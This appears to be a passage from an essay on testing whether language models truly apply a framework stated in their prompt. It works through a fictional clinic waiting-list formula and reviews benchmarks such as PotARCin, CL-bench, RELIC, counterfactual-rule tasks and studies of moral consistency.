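The models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ran a similar study on five later ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in which a few demonstrations show coloured grids before and after some transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule. The ordinary test is to transform one new grid. Beger and colleagues added five more:

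- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that does
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one.

GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. Each of the five models passed all five added tests on between 21% and 58% of puzzles.

Part of that drop occurs because passing five tests is harder than passing one. Beger and colleagues therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with one test repeated five times. Varying the tests exposed more failures, but repetition alone accounts for most of the 25.5%.

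Asking for the rule as a program has a big advantage over asking for it in words, because anyone can run the program and compare its output with the model's other answers. When a model wrote a correct program but made a mistake on another test, the mistake matched the program's output only 21.1% of the time. So the model usually wasn't following a slightly different rule of its own. This figure is easy to misread, since a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. It covers only the mistakes and doesn't measure how often they occur.

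The puzzles were public, and some of the models had probably trained on them. On 50 new puzzles, the share passing all five tests fell to between 1% and 8%. Those low scores should be treated with some caution because the models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and the only human check was that at least one colleague of each puzzle's author could solve it.

Even on the ordinary test, a model that succeeds once may not succeed every time. According to *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of ten grids for 93% of the rules in a related benchmark, but all ten for only 23%.

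The gap between describing a strategy and carrying it out also depends on the prompt. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a study of competition between firms in spatial markets, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini usually had a smaller gap. Under one of the five prompts it had no gap, but its success rate was still only 26%.

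Not every test finds a gap between explaining a framework and applying it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) looked for cases where a model states an invented physical law correctly but then computes with the real one, and found none in 45 predictions. However, a model sometimes dropped or distorted a correctly stated rule when rewriting it for use.

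### When the framework is in the prompt

The models in the potemkin study had learned what a haiku is during training, so their definitions were recall. A definition is even weaker evidence of adoption when the framework is in the prompt, because the model can copy it. An evaluator should give a model no credit for restating the clinic's formula.

Failures are easier to interpret when the prompt supplies the rule, because the model can't have lacked it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this in *KLEAR* to separate ignorance from misapplication. Starting from Korean exam questions, they wrote 287 harder ones that require the same knowledge but more work to apply it, and tested eight models with and without that knowledge in the prompt. With the knowledge supplied, all but one of the models scored at least 83% on questions about whether a case meets the condition of a single rule. Scores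 ranged from 63% to 94% on questions where two or more rules compete for the same case.

The exact scores are weak evidence of how models do on ordinary questions, because Kim and colleagues built their questions from items that most of their first three models had failed and kept only those that a weaker model also got wrong. The difference between the two kinds of question matters more. Suppose the clinic adds a rule that anyone who has waited ten years gets the next place, whatever the weights. A claimant with ten years and no refusals has a weight of 10, and one with three years and two refusals has a weight of 12. A model could explain both rules, calculate both weights correctly and still wrongly give the place to the second claimant.

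A model that writes a 5-8-5 haiku isn't falling back on a default answer, but a model that ignores the clinic's formula may be. If it explains the formula and then chooses A, it may be unable to apply the formula, or able to apply it and not doing so. To find out which, an evaluator can ask for A's and B's weights in one conversation and for the choice between them in another. If the weights are correct and the model still chooses A, that suggests it fell back on the default. If the weights are wrong, that suggests it can't apply the formula. The conversations have to be separate because a model that has just written "A: 1, B: 4" is more likely to choose B.

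The three tasks from the potemkin study also work here, and a short program can mark them all. The model can classify past decisions as following the formula or not, invent a case in which one refusal outweighs a longer wait, or change a single number in A's record so that A gets the place. For the last task, changing the wait to five years or the refusals to three would work, but two refusals would only produce a tie. A model that has learned only that refusals help might well choose two.

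## Questions whose answers the framework implies but does not state

The clinic's formula implies answers to many questions, such as whether three refusals outweigh six extra years of waiting. D, with one year of waiting and three refusals, has a weight of 8. A new claimant, G, has waited seven years without a refusal and has a weight of 7, so D gets the place.

A *novel-consequence probe* is a question whose answer follows from the framework but doesn't appear in the prompt or, as far as anyone can check, in the training data. A model can't copy the answer, but it can still guess it or reach it for an unrelated reason, so an evaluator has to pick questions on which guesses and unrelated reasons usually give a different answer. Researchers who implant false beliefs by training ask similar questions about those beliefs, which are in the model's weights instead of the prompt.

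### Building a probe

For the clinic, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Derive a consequence and check it. A short program can do this for a formula. For an essay, several readers should work out the answer separately, and the evaluator should drop the question if they disagree.
2. Search the prompt for the answer. The formula alone doesn't compare D with G, but an essay might remark that a few refusals can outweigh many years, which would give the answer away. So would a past decision with similar numbers.
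3. Ask the question without the formula, leaving in the facts about D and G. If the model already chooses D, the probe can't show that the formula had any effect.
4. Among the questions that remain, prefer those where the default answer contradicts the framework. A model with no firm view about D and G would choose D about half the time by luck. If G is also the urgent case, the default is more likely to be G every time.

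The third step only works if the question makes sense without the framework, as "Who should get the place?" does. "Who has more weight?" has no answer until someone defines weight, so a model's failure to answer it shows nothing about its defaults.

Some consequences take more work to see than others:

| Question | Formula's answer | Likely default |
|---|---|---|
| D (1 year, 3 refusals) or G (7 years, none)? | D, with 8 against 7 | G, who has waited much longer |
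| D, H (10 years, none) or J (3 years, 2 refusals)? | J, with 12 against H's 10 and D's 8 | H, who has waited longest |
| E (5 years, none) is ahead of K (1 year, 2 refusals). If the clinic postpones its decision for a year and refuses nobody, who will be ahead? | K, with 8 against 6 | E, because both wait the same extra year |

J has neither the longest wait nor the most refusals, so a model that uses only one of those facts will get the question wrong. The question about E and K is harder. Each extra year adds 2^(earlier refusals) to a claimant's weight, which is 4 for K and 1 for E. In an ordinary queue, a delay never changes the order, and nothing in the prompt suggests that this queue is different. A right answer is therefore impressive, but a wrong one is harder to interpret because the model may have applied the formula incorrectly.

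### How much a correct answer is worth

Probability theory gives a way to measure how strongly a set of answers supports uptake over vocabulary copying:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(answers | uptake) / P(answers | copying)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that has adopted the framework gives the formula's answer to a probe 90% of the time, and a model that only copies vocabulary gives it 20% of the time. Each such answer then favours adoption by 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5 to 1. If the probes are independent, five such answers favour it by 4.5^5, or about 1,800 to 1.

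Now suppose the evaluator picks cases where the formula and the default usually agree, so that a model that has only copied the vocabulary gives the formula's answer 85% of the time.

| Chance that copying gives the formula's answer | One pass | Five passes | Four passes and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 to 1 | about 1,800 to 1 | about 51 to 1 |
| 85% | 1.06 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |

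Five correct answers in the second row give almost no evidence that the model has adopted the framework. It would take about 130 passes in a row to match the evidence from five in the first row, and a model that is right 90% of the time would hardly ever manage that. In the first row, one failure favours copying by 8 to 1, but four passes more than outweigh it.

These figures assume that copying gives the formula's answer 20% of the time. If the true rate is 40%, five passes favor adoption by about 58 to 1 instead of 1,800 to 1. The evaluator can estimate the rate by asking the probes without the formula, but a handful of answers isn't enough, since two formula answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. It also helps to repeat the probes with the heading and the word "weight" in the prompt but without the formula, in case the vocabulary alone makes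 refusals count for more in the model's answers.

The calculation also assumes that passing one probe doesn't make a copying model more likely to pass the next. Suppose all five probes resemble D against G, with the right answer always the claimant who has the most refusals. Suppose also that the 20% arises because one copying model in five always favours whoever has the most refusals, and the rest never do. Such a model passes all five probes, so the chance of five passes under copying is 20% rather than 0.20^5, or about 0.03%. Under uptake the chance is still 0.90^5, or 59%, so the five passes favour uptake by only about 3 to 1.

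More questions of the same type wouldn't help, because the model that favours refusals would pass them all, while a model that had adopted the framework would sometimes get one wrong. One question about D, H and J would help a lot, because the shortcut gives D and the formula gives J. Asking the same question five times would be even worse, since whatever led the model to the right answer once will probably do so again.

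### What CL-bench measures

CL-bench, which Dou and colleagues released in February 2026, tests models on unfamiliar frameworks. Experts spent about 20 hours on each of its 500 contexts. Its 1,899 tasks include deciding cases under a fictional legal system, playing games with new rules, following a product manual and finding a law in experimental data. About half the tasks come in sequences where later tasks depend on earlier answers.

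GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks with their contexts but only 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 without them, so memory alone isn't enough. But removing a context removes the facts of a case along with the rules, and some tasks need only the facts. In one, the context lists the positions of an electron in a magnetic field, and the model must find the angle at which the electron entered the field. The physics is standard, but nobody could find the angle without the positions, so the model's failure without them doesn't show that it needed a new framework. To isolate the effect of the rules, an evaluator would have to remove only the framework and leave the facts in the prompt.

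The scoring makes both figures hard to compare with the pass rates in the clinic calculation. A response has to meet all of a task's criteria, 16.6 on average, and a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently, would solve

0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25

or about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1's score is therefore what one would expect from a model that gets most of each task right. It doesn't prove that the model does so, because criteria aren't independent. If every task had the same number of criteria, a solving rate of 23.7% would fit an average of 24% of criteria met, with total failure on every unsolved task, and would equally fit 95%, with one slip in each.

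In the electron task, GPT-5.2 calculated the correct angle but failed the whole task because it didn't justify its assumption about the field's direction or give units for the position variables. *ContextGuard* (2026) describes a general pattern in which a model follows the main line of reasoning but misses a few scattered requirements. For a framework, the evaluator should score the verdict separately from everything else. The evaluator could also use looser pass marks. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion benchmark built from everyday material such as messages and bank statements, reports results at several thresholds as well as under the strict rule, and the stronger models stay ahead at all of them.

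Many of the criteria also test what the context states outright. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 17,502 of the benchmark's requirements to their origins. The task or context explicitly stated 71.6% of them, and most of the rest came from patterns, examples and repeated structures. Only 0.4% had no basis in the material, so the benchmark is fair in that respect. A stated requirement can still call for an inference, as when a task asks for a ruling that it does not contain. But a score that mixes stated formats, quoted figures and derived verdicts is a poor measure of any one of them.

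Two groups of legal tasks better show how models perform as answers get further from the text. One group supplies regulations and asks the model to find and apply the right provision. All ten models solved more than 29% of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. The other group asks for legal advice on complicated situations, where the model has to weigh evidence and reason from principles. Models did much worse on these tasks, and Qwen 3 Max's score was more than 25 points lower. Longer rubrics probably explain little of this gap. The category that includes legal advice averages 16.7 criteria per task, and the one that includes regulations averages 14.6. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time would solve about 25% and 30% of the tasks, respectively. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

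### Failures from ignoring the context

The errors that Dou and colleagues found in GPT-5.1's failed responses were about as common in those of the other nine models. Across all ten, 55% to 66% of failures involved ignoring something in the context, and 60% to 66% involved misusing something in it. Models that solved more tasks tended to ignore less, but they misused the context in about as large a share of their failures as weaker models did.

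The first range includes responses that overlooked only one clause of the context out of dozens, so it can't be read as the share of failures in which the model fell back on what it already knew. In a task about a drone delivery service, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro to launch an urgent delivery of hazardous goods with a command that wasn't in the service's manual. The model refused to use the command because it didn't exist, which it could only have known from the manual, so it had clearly consulted it. But the alternative it wrote left out the required request for airspace and the details of the drone and destination, and the response met two of the four criteria.

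To estimate how often a model returns to its default, an evaluator would need to record the default verdict for each task beforehand, as *When Context Misleads* does. The run without contexts can't supply those verdicts because many of its tasks were missing their facts.

Scores on the benchmark have risen modestly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.8% in the original study. By May 2026 the leaderboard listed 36 models, and according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth with 20.8%. GPT-5.1 reached 28.1% with the added checking procedure cited in *Ask Before You Answer*, but *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* found that twelve other methods did little better than giving the model the whole context.

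Later scores also need more caution than the first ones, because Dou and colleagues put the tasks online and a newer model may have been trained on them. Once a fictional legal system is published, evaluators can't assume it is new to later models, so anyone who wants to reuse a test for years needs a way to keep producing new frameworks.

### Applying an invented grammar

Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC* (2026), used a program that can generate as many frameworks as anyone wants. Each framework is a context-free grammar, a set of replacement rules that determines which strings of symbols are allowed. A tiny invented example has five rules:

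S → X Y

X → Z X

X → t51

Y → t66

Z → t43

Every derivation starts from S. Replacing S gives X Y, replacing X gives Z X Y, and replacing X again gives Z Z X Y. The last three rules then turn this into "t43 t43 t51 t66", so the grammar allows that string. It doesn't allow "t43 t66 t51", because t66 can only come last. The second rule can apply any number of times, so these five rules determine whether each of infinitely many strings is allowed, even though they don't list any of them.

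The benchmark has 200 random grammars, each with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The model reads a grammar and a string and answers yes or no to whether the grammar allows the string. These answers can be checked exactly, unlike translations based on the Kalamang grammar book. Petty and colleagues left out examples of allowed and disallowed strings because a model might learn a superficial difference between them instead of using the rules.

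Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average accuracy, at 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 mini at 63.4% and o4-mini at 59.2%. GPT-4.1 and its smallest version scored about 54%, and three small open models scored just under 50%. Some models were highly accurate on small grammars, but accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of combining rules doubled, and near 500 rules every model was at chance or below it. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, most sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

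In their written reasoning, the GPT-4.1 models often tried to derive short strings from the rules, and sometimes succeeded by trying every possible split. On longer strings they relied on rough cues such as length. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the responses as rule-based or guesses, and the rule-based share peaked for strings of a few symbols, then fell quickly as strings got longer. Some guesses were right. One model correctly rejected a string for lacking a certain symbol, but the grammar didn't contain that symbol, so any string with it would have been invalid.

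The amount of reasoning followed the same course. With standard methods, the work of checking a string grows with

number of rules × (length of string)³

so a string of 10 symbols takes about eight times as much work as one of 5. The models' reasoning grew at first, reached a peak at around a tenth of the length they were allowed, and then got shorter as the strings got longer. OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but the amount they wrote followed the same curve. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also start guessing on hard problems, which they call "quiet quitting". That is a reasonable inference, though the length of hidden reasoning is indirect evidence of what it contains.

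A yes-or-no question about a meaningless grammar is a weak probe, because a model that hasn't adopted the framework has no default that leads it to the wrong answer and can often pass by guessing. If a model that has adopted the framework answers correctly 90% of the time and one that guesses does so 50% of the time, a pass favors adoption by only 1.8 to 1. It takes 13 independent passes to match five of the better clinic probes. A program can easily generate 13 questions, but they should include plenty of strings that fit the grammar and plenty that don't. On strings of 50 symbols, the two smaller GPT-4.1 models answered yes nearly every time, so their correct yes answers were almost no evidence of adoption. GPT-4.1 leaned towards no at every length.

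Petty and colleagues ran the OpenAI models in April and early May 2025, and current models would probably do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, succeeded at planning with random names, which required following abstract rules through many steps. The benchmark can also be made harder by having the program produce disallowed strings that differ from an allowed string by a small edit, instead of random ones.

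### Weak reasoning and missing uptake

These results support an objection to the whole method. A model that fails on a long string may have adopted the grammar completely but made a mistake in the derivation. If so, a novel-consequence probe measures how well a model reasons, and a capable model that has not adopted the framework could be mistaken for a weak model that has.

The objection is right about single failures, but whether it matters depends partly on why someone is asking. If a model fails to apply the formula, through weak reasoning or for some other reason, the clinic gets the wrong claimant and, by the definition of uptake, the formula didn't determine the answer. The remedies differ, though. Weak reasoning calls for a simpler rule, a calculator or a better model, which would do little for a model that can apply the formula but keeps choosing the urgent case.

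An evaluator can tell these apart by varying the difficulty of the cases and their conflict with the default separately. An easy case would give the number of refusals for each claimant. A hard one would give two long files from which the model has to count them. Half the cases of each kind would have a default that agrees with the formula, and half a default that contradicts it. The invented scores below show what three different models might do:

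| Model | Easy, default agrees | Easy, default conflicts | Hard, default agrees | Hard, default conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula but reasons poorly | 98% | 97% | 70% | 69% |
| Ignores the formula | 98% | 10% | 97% | 11% |
| Applies the formula until it gets hard | 98% | 96% | 96% | 20% |

Poor reasoning hurts performance about equally whether or not the default agrees. A model that ignores the formula fails even the easy conflicting cases. The model in the bottom row is the most worrying in practice because it would get nearly full marks on a test made up of easy cases. It resembles the models that gave up on long strings, except that it falls back on a default instead of guessing.

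Another control is to do the arithmetic for the model. The evaluator puts D's weight of 8 and G's weight of 7 in the prompt, next to the formula, and asks who should get the place. If the model still chooses G, the arithmetic can't have been the reason. If it switches to D, the arithmetic was probably the problem, although seeing the two numbers side by side may also have led it to apply a rule it would otherwise have ignored. *CLBench-V* (2026), which tests models on contexts that include images, separates its tasks in a similar way, with one level for finding information in the context, one for applying new information and one for learning new knowledge. A similar test for the clinic would keep the separate questions about the weights and the choice, and add one about how often the clinic refused D.

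We can also test the clinic's arithmetic in a setting where nobody has a view about the right answer. A shop might award a prize to the customer with the most points, where points equal months as a member × 2^(number of purchases). A model that gets the shop's prize right but the clinic's place wrong can handle powers of two.

To test whether the models had failed because they misunderstood the task, Petty and colleagues trained two small Gemma 3 models on grammars, strings and correct answers. Accuracy didn't change significantly, which suggests that the models understood the task but couldn't do it. However, the test covered only models that started at chance, and yes-or-no answers alone may be too little to learn from. Petty and colleagues also found that models that handle longer strings do better on other benchmarks, but those benchmarks include tests of both reasoning and instruction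 following, so the correlation can't show which of the two was lacking.

Giving a model more time to reason is the easiest check, but the results are ambiguous. On CL-bench, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%, and the largest average gain for any model was 5.7 points, for Kimi K2. One might expect larger gains if poor reasoning were the main cause of failure, unless the extra effort went into the main problem and the response still failed because of its layout. A large gain would be just as hard to interpret, since a model that reasons for longer may calculate more accurately and may also be more likely to notice that its default answer contradicts the formula. The evaluator can distinguish these effects by checking which cases improve. Better arithmetic should help on all the hard cases, while overriding the default answer should help mainly where it conflicts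 with the formula, including on easy cases.

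## What should stay the same and what should change when the case or the rules change

A model that gives the place to D rather than G may have applied the clinic's formula, or it may only have favoured the person with the most refusals. An evaluator can test which by changing one thing in the prompt, asking again and comparing both answers with what the formula implies.

An evaluator can change something the framework treats as irrelevant and check that the answer stays the same (an *invariance test*), or change something it treats as relevant and check that the answer changes in a predicted way (a *directed-change test*). Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought both tests into language research in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapting them from a software engineering method that checks how a program's outputs relate to one another when there is no list of correct ones. They tested several programs,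 including commercial ones that rate tweets about airlines as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another shouldn't change the rating, but it changed Google's in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame." shouldn't make a tweet more positive, but Google's rating rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

A program that didn't react to the insult would pass, so this test is too lenient to show that a model has adopted a framework. The evaluator should work out the new answer in advance and count any other answer as a failure.

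### Changes to one clinic case

D has waited one year and has three refusals. G has waited seven years and has none.

| Change | D's weight | G's weight | Who should get the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 | D |
| Both claimants get new names | 8 | 7 | D |
| G's condition becomes urgent | 8 | 7 | D |
| G has waited two more years | 8 | 9 | G |
| The clinic has refused D only twice | 4 | 7 | G |
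| New rule: weight = years waited + earlier refusals | 4 | 7 | G |

The formula ignores urgency, so that change belongs with the new names.

A model that always favours the longest wait picks G in every row, so it passes both invariance tests. An evaluator who looked only at the answers after each change would also credit it with the last three rows, even though it got the original case wrong by not choosing D. A model that starts with D and switches whenever the prompt looks different passes every directed-change test but fails both invariance tests. An evaluator would be safer giving credit only when a model correctly answers the original case, an irrelevant change and a relevant change, which a coin toss would do one time in eight.

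Published tests don't always include both edits that should change the answer and edits that shouldn't. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026), researchers moved a king or a pawn in 25 chess puzzles, and the model chose a different move in 96% of the altered positions. They measured only whether the move changed, and a model that picked moves at random would have changed its moves too. *Vis2State* (2026) includes both kinds of edit, although it tests saved programs for solving visual puzzles, not a model's own verdicts. On two sets of 200 questions, the programs found the new answer after 98.0% and 93.5% of the edits that should change it, and kept the old answer after 100% and 98.5% of the edits that shouldn't.

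### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Changing the rule is the most direct test of whether a model is using the text in its prompt. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 familiar tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They changed conditions that people normally assume, such as counting in base ten, but kept the general method of solving each task the same. In base nine, for example, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62.

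A model might fail such a task because it never took in the new condition. Each task therefore came with a simpler comprehension check, such as asking for the next number in base nine. These are GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
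| Predicting what Python code does | Lists count from one, not zero | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The numbers on the cards must be mixed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base nine but not add in it, and on the altered chess task it scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

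Another task, writing programs, shows why an evaluator has to choose cases where the altered rule matters. When list positions were numbered from one instead of zero, the success rate of GPT-4's programs fell from 87.4% to 68.2% across all 164 problems. On the 53 problems where an ordinary program would have failed under the new rule, it fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. The other 111 problems made the model look more adaptable than it was, because an ordinary program could still solve them.

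The altered tasks may be harder, but difficulty doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues accept that there may be no objective measure of difficulty, and they suspect that people would also do worse if they were short of time. With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, so it could do much of what it had failed to do without them. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, which fits the view that adopting a framework is a matter of degree.

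A similar dispute arose over analogy puzzles that use a rearranged alphabet. Critics took language models' failures on these puzzles as evidence that the models don't reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that models can generalise to these puzzles too.

### Newer models and altered rules

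Models newer than GPT-4 still have this problem. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 frontier models by giving them the complete formal rules of a small programming language and programs to run. In one version, familiar symbols had their meanings swapped, so that + meant subtract and 2 + 2 came to 0. In another, symbols from a rare ancient script replaced the familiar ones, which removed the usual cue without adding a false one. The models predicted a program's final result with up to 90% accuracy under the ordinary rules. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points as the meanings changed and the programs became more complex.

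Those figures combine the effects of strange rules and long programs. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler task, in which a model only had to say whether a program would run or break a rule and, if so, which rule. When * and / exchange meanings, for instance, 5 * 0 is a division by zero and 5 / 0 is harmless. The open-source models in the study still did especially badly with altered meanings, so having to write out a long calculation can't fully explain the poor results.

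Models trained to reason at length make the same kind of mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an altered Fibonacci rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and solved the original puzzle instead. Children can do better with some riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites research in which three- to seven-year-olds gradually learned to tell trick riddles from questions with a plain answer.

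The most recent evidence is mixed. Kelly and colleagues found that models still answered the familiar version of a changed question, while the study of invented physical laws found that models did not revert to real physics. Models seem most likely to fail when a changed rule still looks familiar. This is another reason to keep the word "weight" when changing the clinic's formula, since a new name would signal the change.

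### Contradictions within a moral theory

Arithmetic and programming languages have exact rules. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for consistency in moral theories, which don't, and in *Incoherent by Design?* they report contradiction rates of up to 78%. They built four scenarios around three tensions:

- Truth against consequences: someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store.
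- Fairness against efficiency: a library manager divides limited money between busy branches and small ones.
- Emotion against cold reasoning: a hospital director funds pain care for 10 dying children instead of a clinic that would save 50 adults a year. In another scenario, a manager has to enforce a dismissal policy against a remorseful employee.

Each scenario had three prompts meant to bring out deontological reasoning, three for utilitarian reasoning and three for virtue ethics. No prompt named its theory, and every one ended with "Is this morally correct?" Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B each answered all 36 prompts, for a total of 108 responses.

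Agents built on Google's Gemini, together with human annotators, then translated each response into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The translation can make a conflict precise even when the responses are gently worded. For example, "It is obligatory to tell her the truth" and "it is permissible not to tell her the truth" cannot both hold. Each model gave three responses for each combination of scenario and theory, and the researchers counted how many of the three possible pairs conflicted.

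| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother with dementia | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Library | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Hospital | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Employee | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All four | 9 of 36 | 7 of 36 | 3 of 36 |

The 78% is the 7 of 9 in the top row. Over the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%, and Llama produced 10 of the 19. The pairs overlap, so one odd response out of three can put two pairs in conflict. The paper prints averages of 0.22 for utilitarianism and 0.1375 for virtue ethics, but its entries average 0.19 and 0.08.

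The prompts are a bigger problem than the sample, because they don't always ask about the same thing. One deontological prompt about the mother describes the lie as a violation of a universal duty and asks whether "this" is morally correct. Another describes telling her the truth as rigid rule-following and asks the same question. A strict opponent of lying should say no to the first and yes to the second. Translating the responses into logic helps because it lets us compare their claims rather than their yes-or-no answers. But each prompt also argues for a different duty, so the comparison is partly a directed-change test, although Nokhiz and colleagues score it as an invariance test.

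The translation also counts some pairs as conflicts that aren't contradictions. In one response about the mother, Llama wrote that the choice's moral correctness depends on motivations and consequences. In another, it wrote that correctness depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long term. The formal versions are roughly

M ↔ B

M ↔ O(W ∧ E)

where M means that the choice is morally correct, B that motivations and consequences form its basis, and O(W ∧ E) that there is an obligation to do the weighing and the considering. Both lines are true if M, B and O(W ∧ E) are all true, so they don't contradict each other. The paper counts them as a conflict because B and O(W ∧ E) differ in meaning.

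All three models are small or mid-sized. Each answered each prompt only once, so it is unclear how often the same prompt would have produced conflicting responses. No prompt named or stated a theory, so the results are also weak evidence of whether the models adopted one. One of GPT-OSS-20B's responses to a deontological prompt went through Kantian, consequentialist and care ethics before reaching a verdict. The study's main idea is to check whether a model's responses are consistent with each other within a single theory. This would work better if the prompt stated the theory and the question always referred to the same act.

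### When a different answer is the right one

The study's only conflict over the library shows how a model can seem inconsistent because it is applying a theory. In one utilitarian prompt, money for small rural branches would do more good than money for city branches. In the other, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. Llama endorsed the rural branches in reply to the first. In reply to the second, it said that favouring the busy branches might be justifiable on utilitarian grounds, though it ultimately preferred a more equal approach. Utilitarians judge by outcomes, and the two prompts described different outcomes, so the verdict should change.

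A vague framework can also excuse a difference between answers. Deontologists disagree about whether the duty not to lie has exceptions, so a model told only to reason as a deontologist could defend either answer about the mother. The clinic's essay would leave some cases open in the same way. An evaluator can drop such cases or accept "the framework doesn't settle this" as a correct answer. Even when either answer is defensible, though, the model should not switch between them because of an irrelevant change, such as different formatting.

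### Details that should make no difference

An invariance test can reword a case without changing its facts, or it can add facts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 distractors, half short stories and half images. Some were pleasant, such as a picnic, some were neutral, and some were unpleasant, such as a foul smell. The researchers placed these before moral questions and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

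Llama 3.2 3B was about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the plainly moral action after an unpleasant story than with no story. Most of that drop came from having any unrelated story in the prompt, since no model's drop was more than 9 points when compared with a neutral story. The story's tone clearly mattered when Gemma 3 4B judged everyday behaviour. Unpleasant stories raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 48 points over no story and 53 over a neutral one. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger in some models.

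A model whose probability of choosing an action falls from 95% to 65% still favours that action, so a shift in probability doesn't always change the verdict. Three of the four models that read the stories were small, and the effects were weaker in the fourth, GPT-4.1. Shaw and colleagues also concede that moral irrelevance is a matter of judgement. This is much less of a problem with a stated framework, because under the clinic's formula a picnic is irrelevant regardless of anyone's opinion.

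A model may also fail because it can't pick out the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones. Kilov and colleagues compared six models with non-experts on 12 published moral scenarios, then on 12 new ones with irrelevant details mixed in. In each experiment, nearly 600 people without special training in ethics judged pairs of responses. On the published scenarios, every model did at least as well as the non-experts. On the new ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than the non-experts at identifying the morally relevant features. The estimates for Claude, converted into probabilities, mean that a judge would prefer its list of features to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

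The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers chose the best of several human responses to each scenario but used each model's first. They did this in both experiments, though, so it doesn't obviously explain the reversal. Professional philosophers also scored no better than other people, which is more worrying, because it suggests that either the task needs no expertise or the judges couldn't recognise it.

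An evaluator who gives the model long files on the clinic's claimants could also ask it which facts in the files the formula uses. If the model lists the right facts but still chooses the wrong claimant, the irrelevant details probably didn't cause the error.

### Consistency without an answer key

In September 2026, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposed four conditions that a model's decisions should meet whatever values it is supposed to have:

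- *Stability*: paraphrases don't change how often the model takes an action.
- *Monotonicity*: as one morally relevant quantity grows, that rate moves in one direction or stays level.
- *Decisiveness*: repeated runs of the same prompt mostly agree.
- *Pareto viability*: when everyone affected prefers an option and every authority permits it, the model chooses it.

Monotonicity is the net change in the rate divided by the total movement, with a correction for chance. If the rate falls from 90% to 60%, 40% and 20%, then rises to 30%, the net change is 60 percentage points and the total movement is 80, so the score is 0.75 before the correction. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so it is zero if the score on any condition is zero.

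Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, faced three dilemmas in simulated jobs, each with five wordings and five levels of severity. No model averaged above 0.75, and at one severity level, changing only the wording moved Claude's rate by 99 percentage points. Some changes in the models' responses were appropriate. For example, Claude recommended an upgrade to a confused elderly customer 96% of the time when it cost almost nothing and 2% when it cost half her monthly pension.

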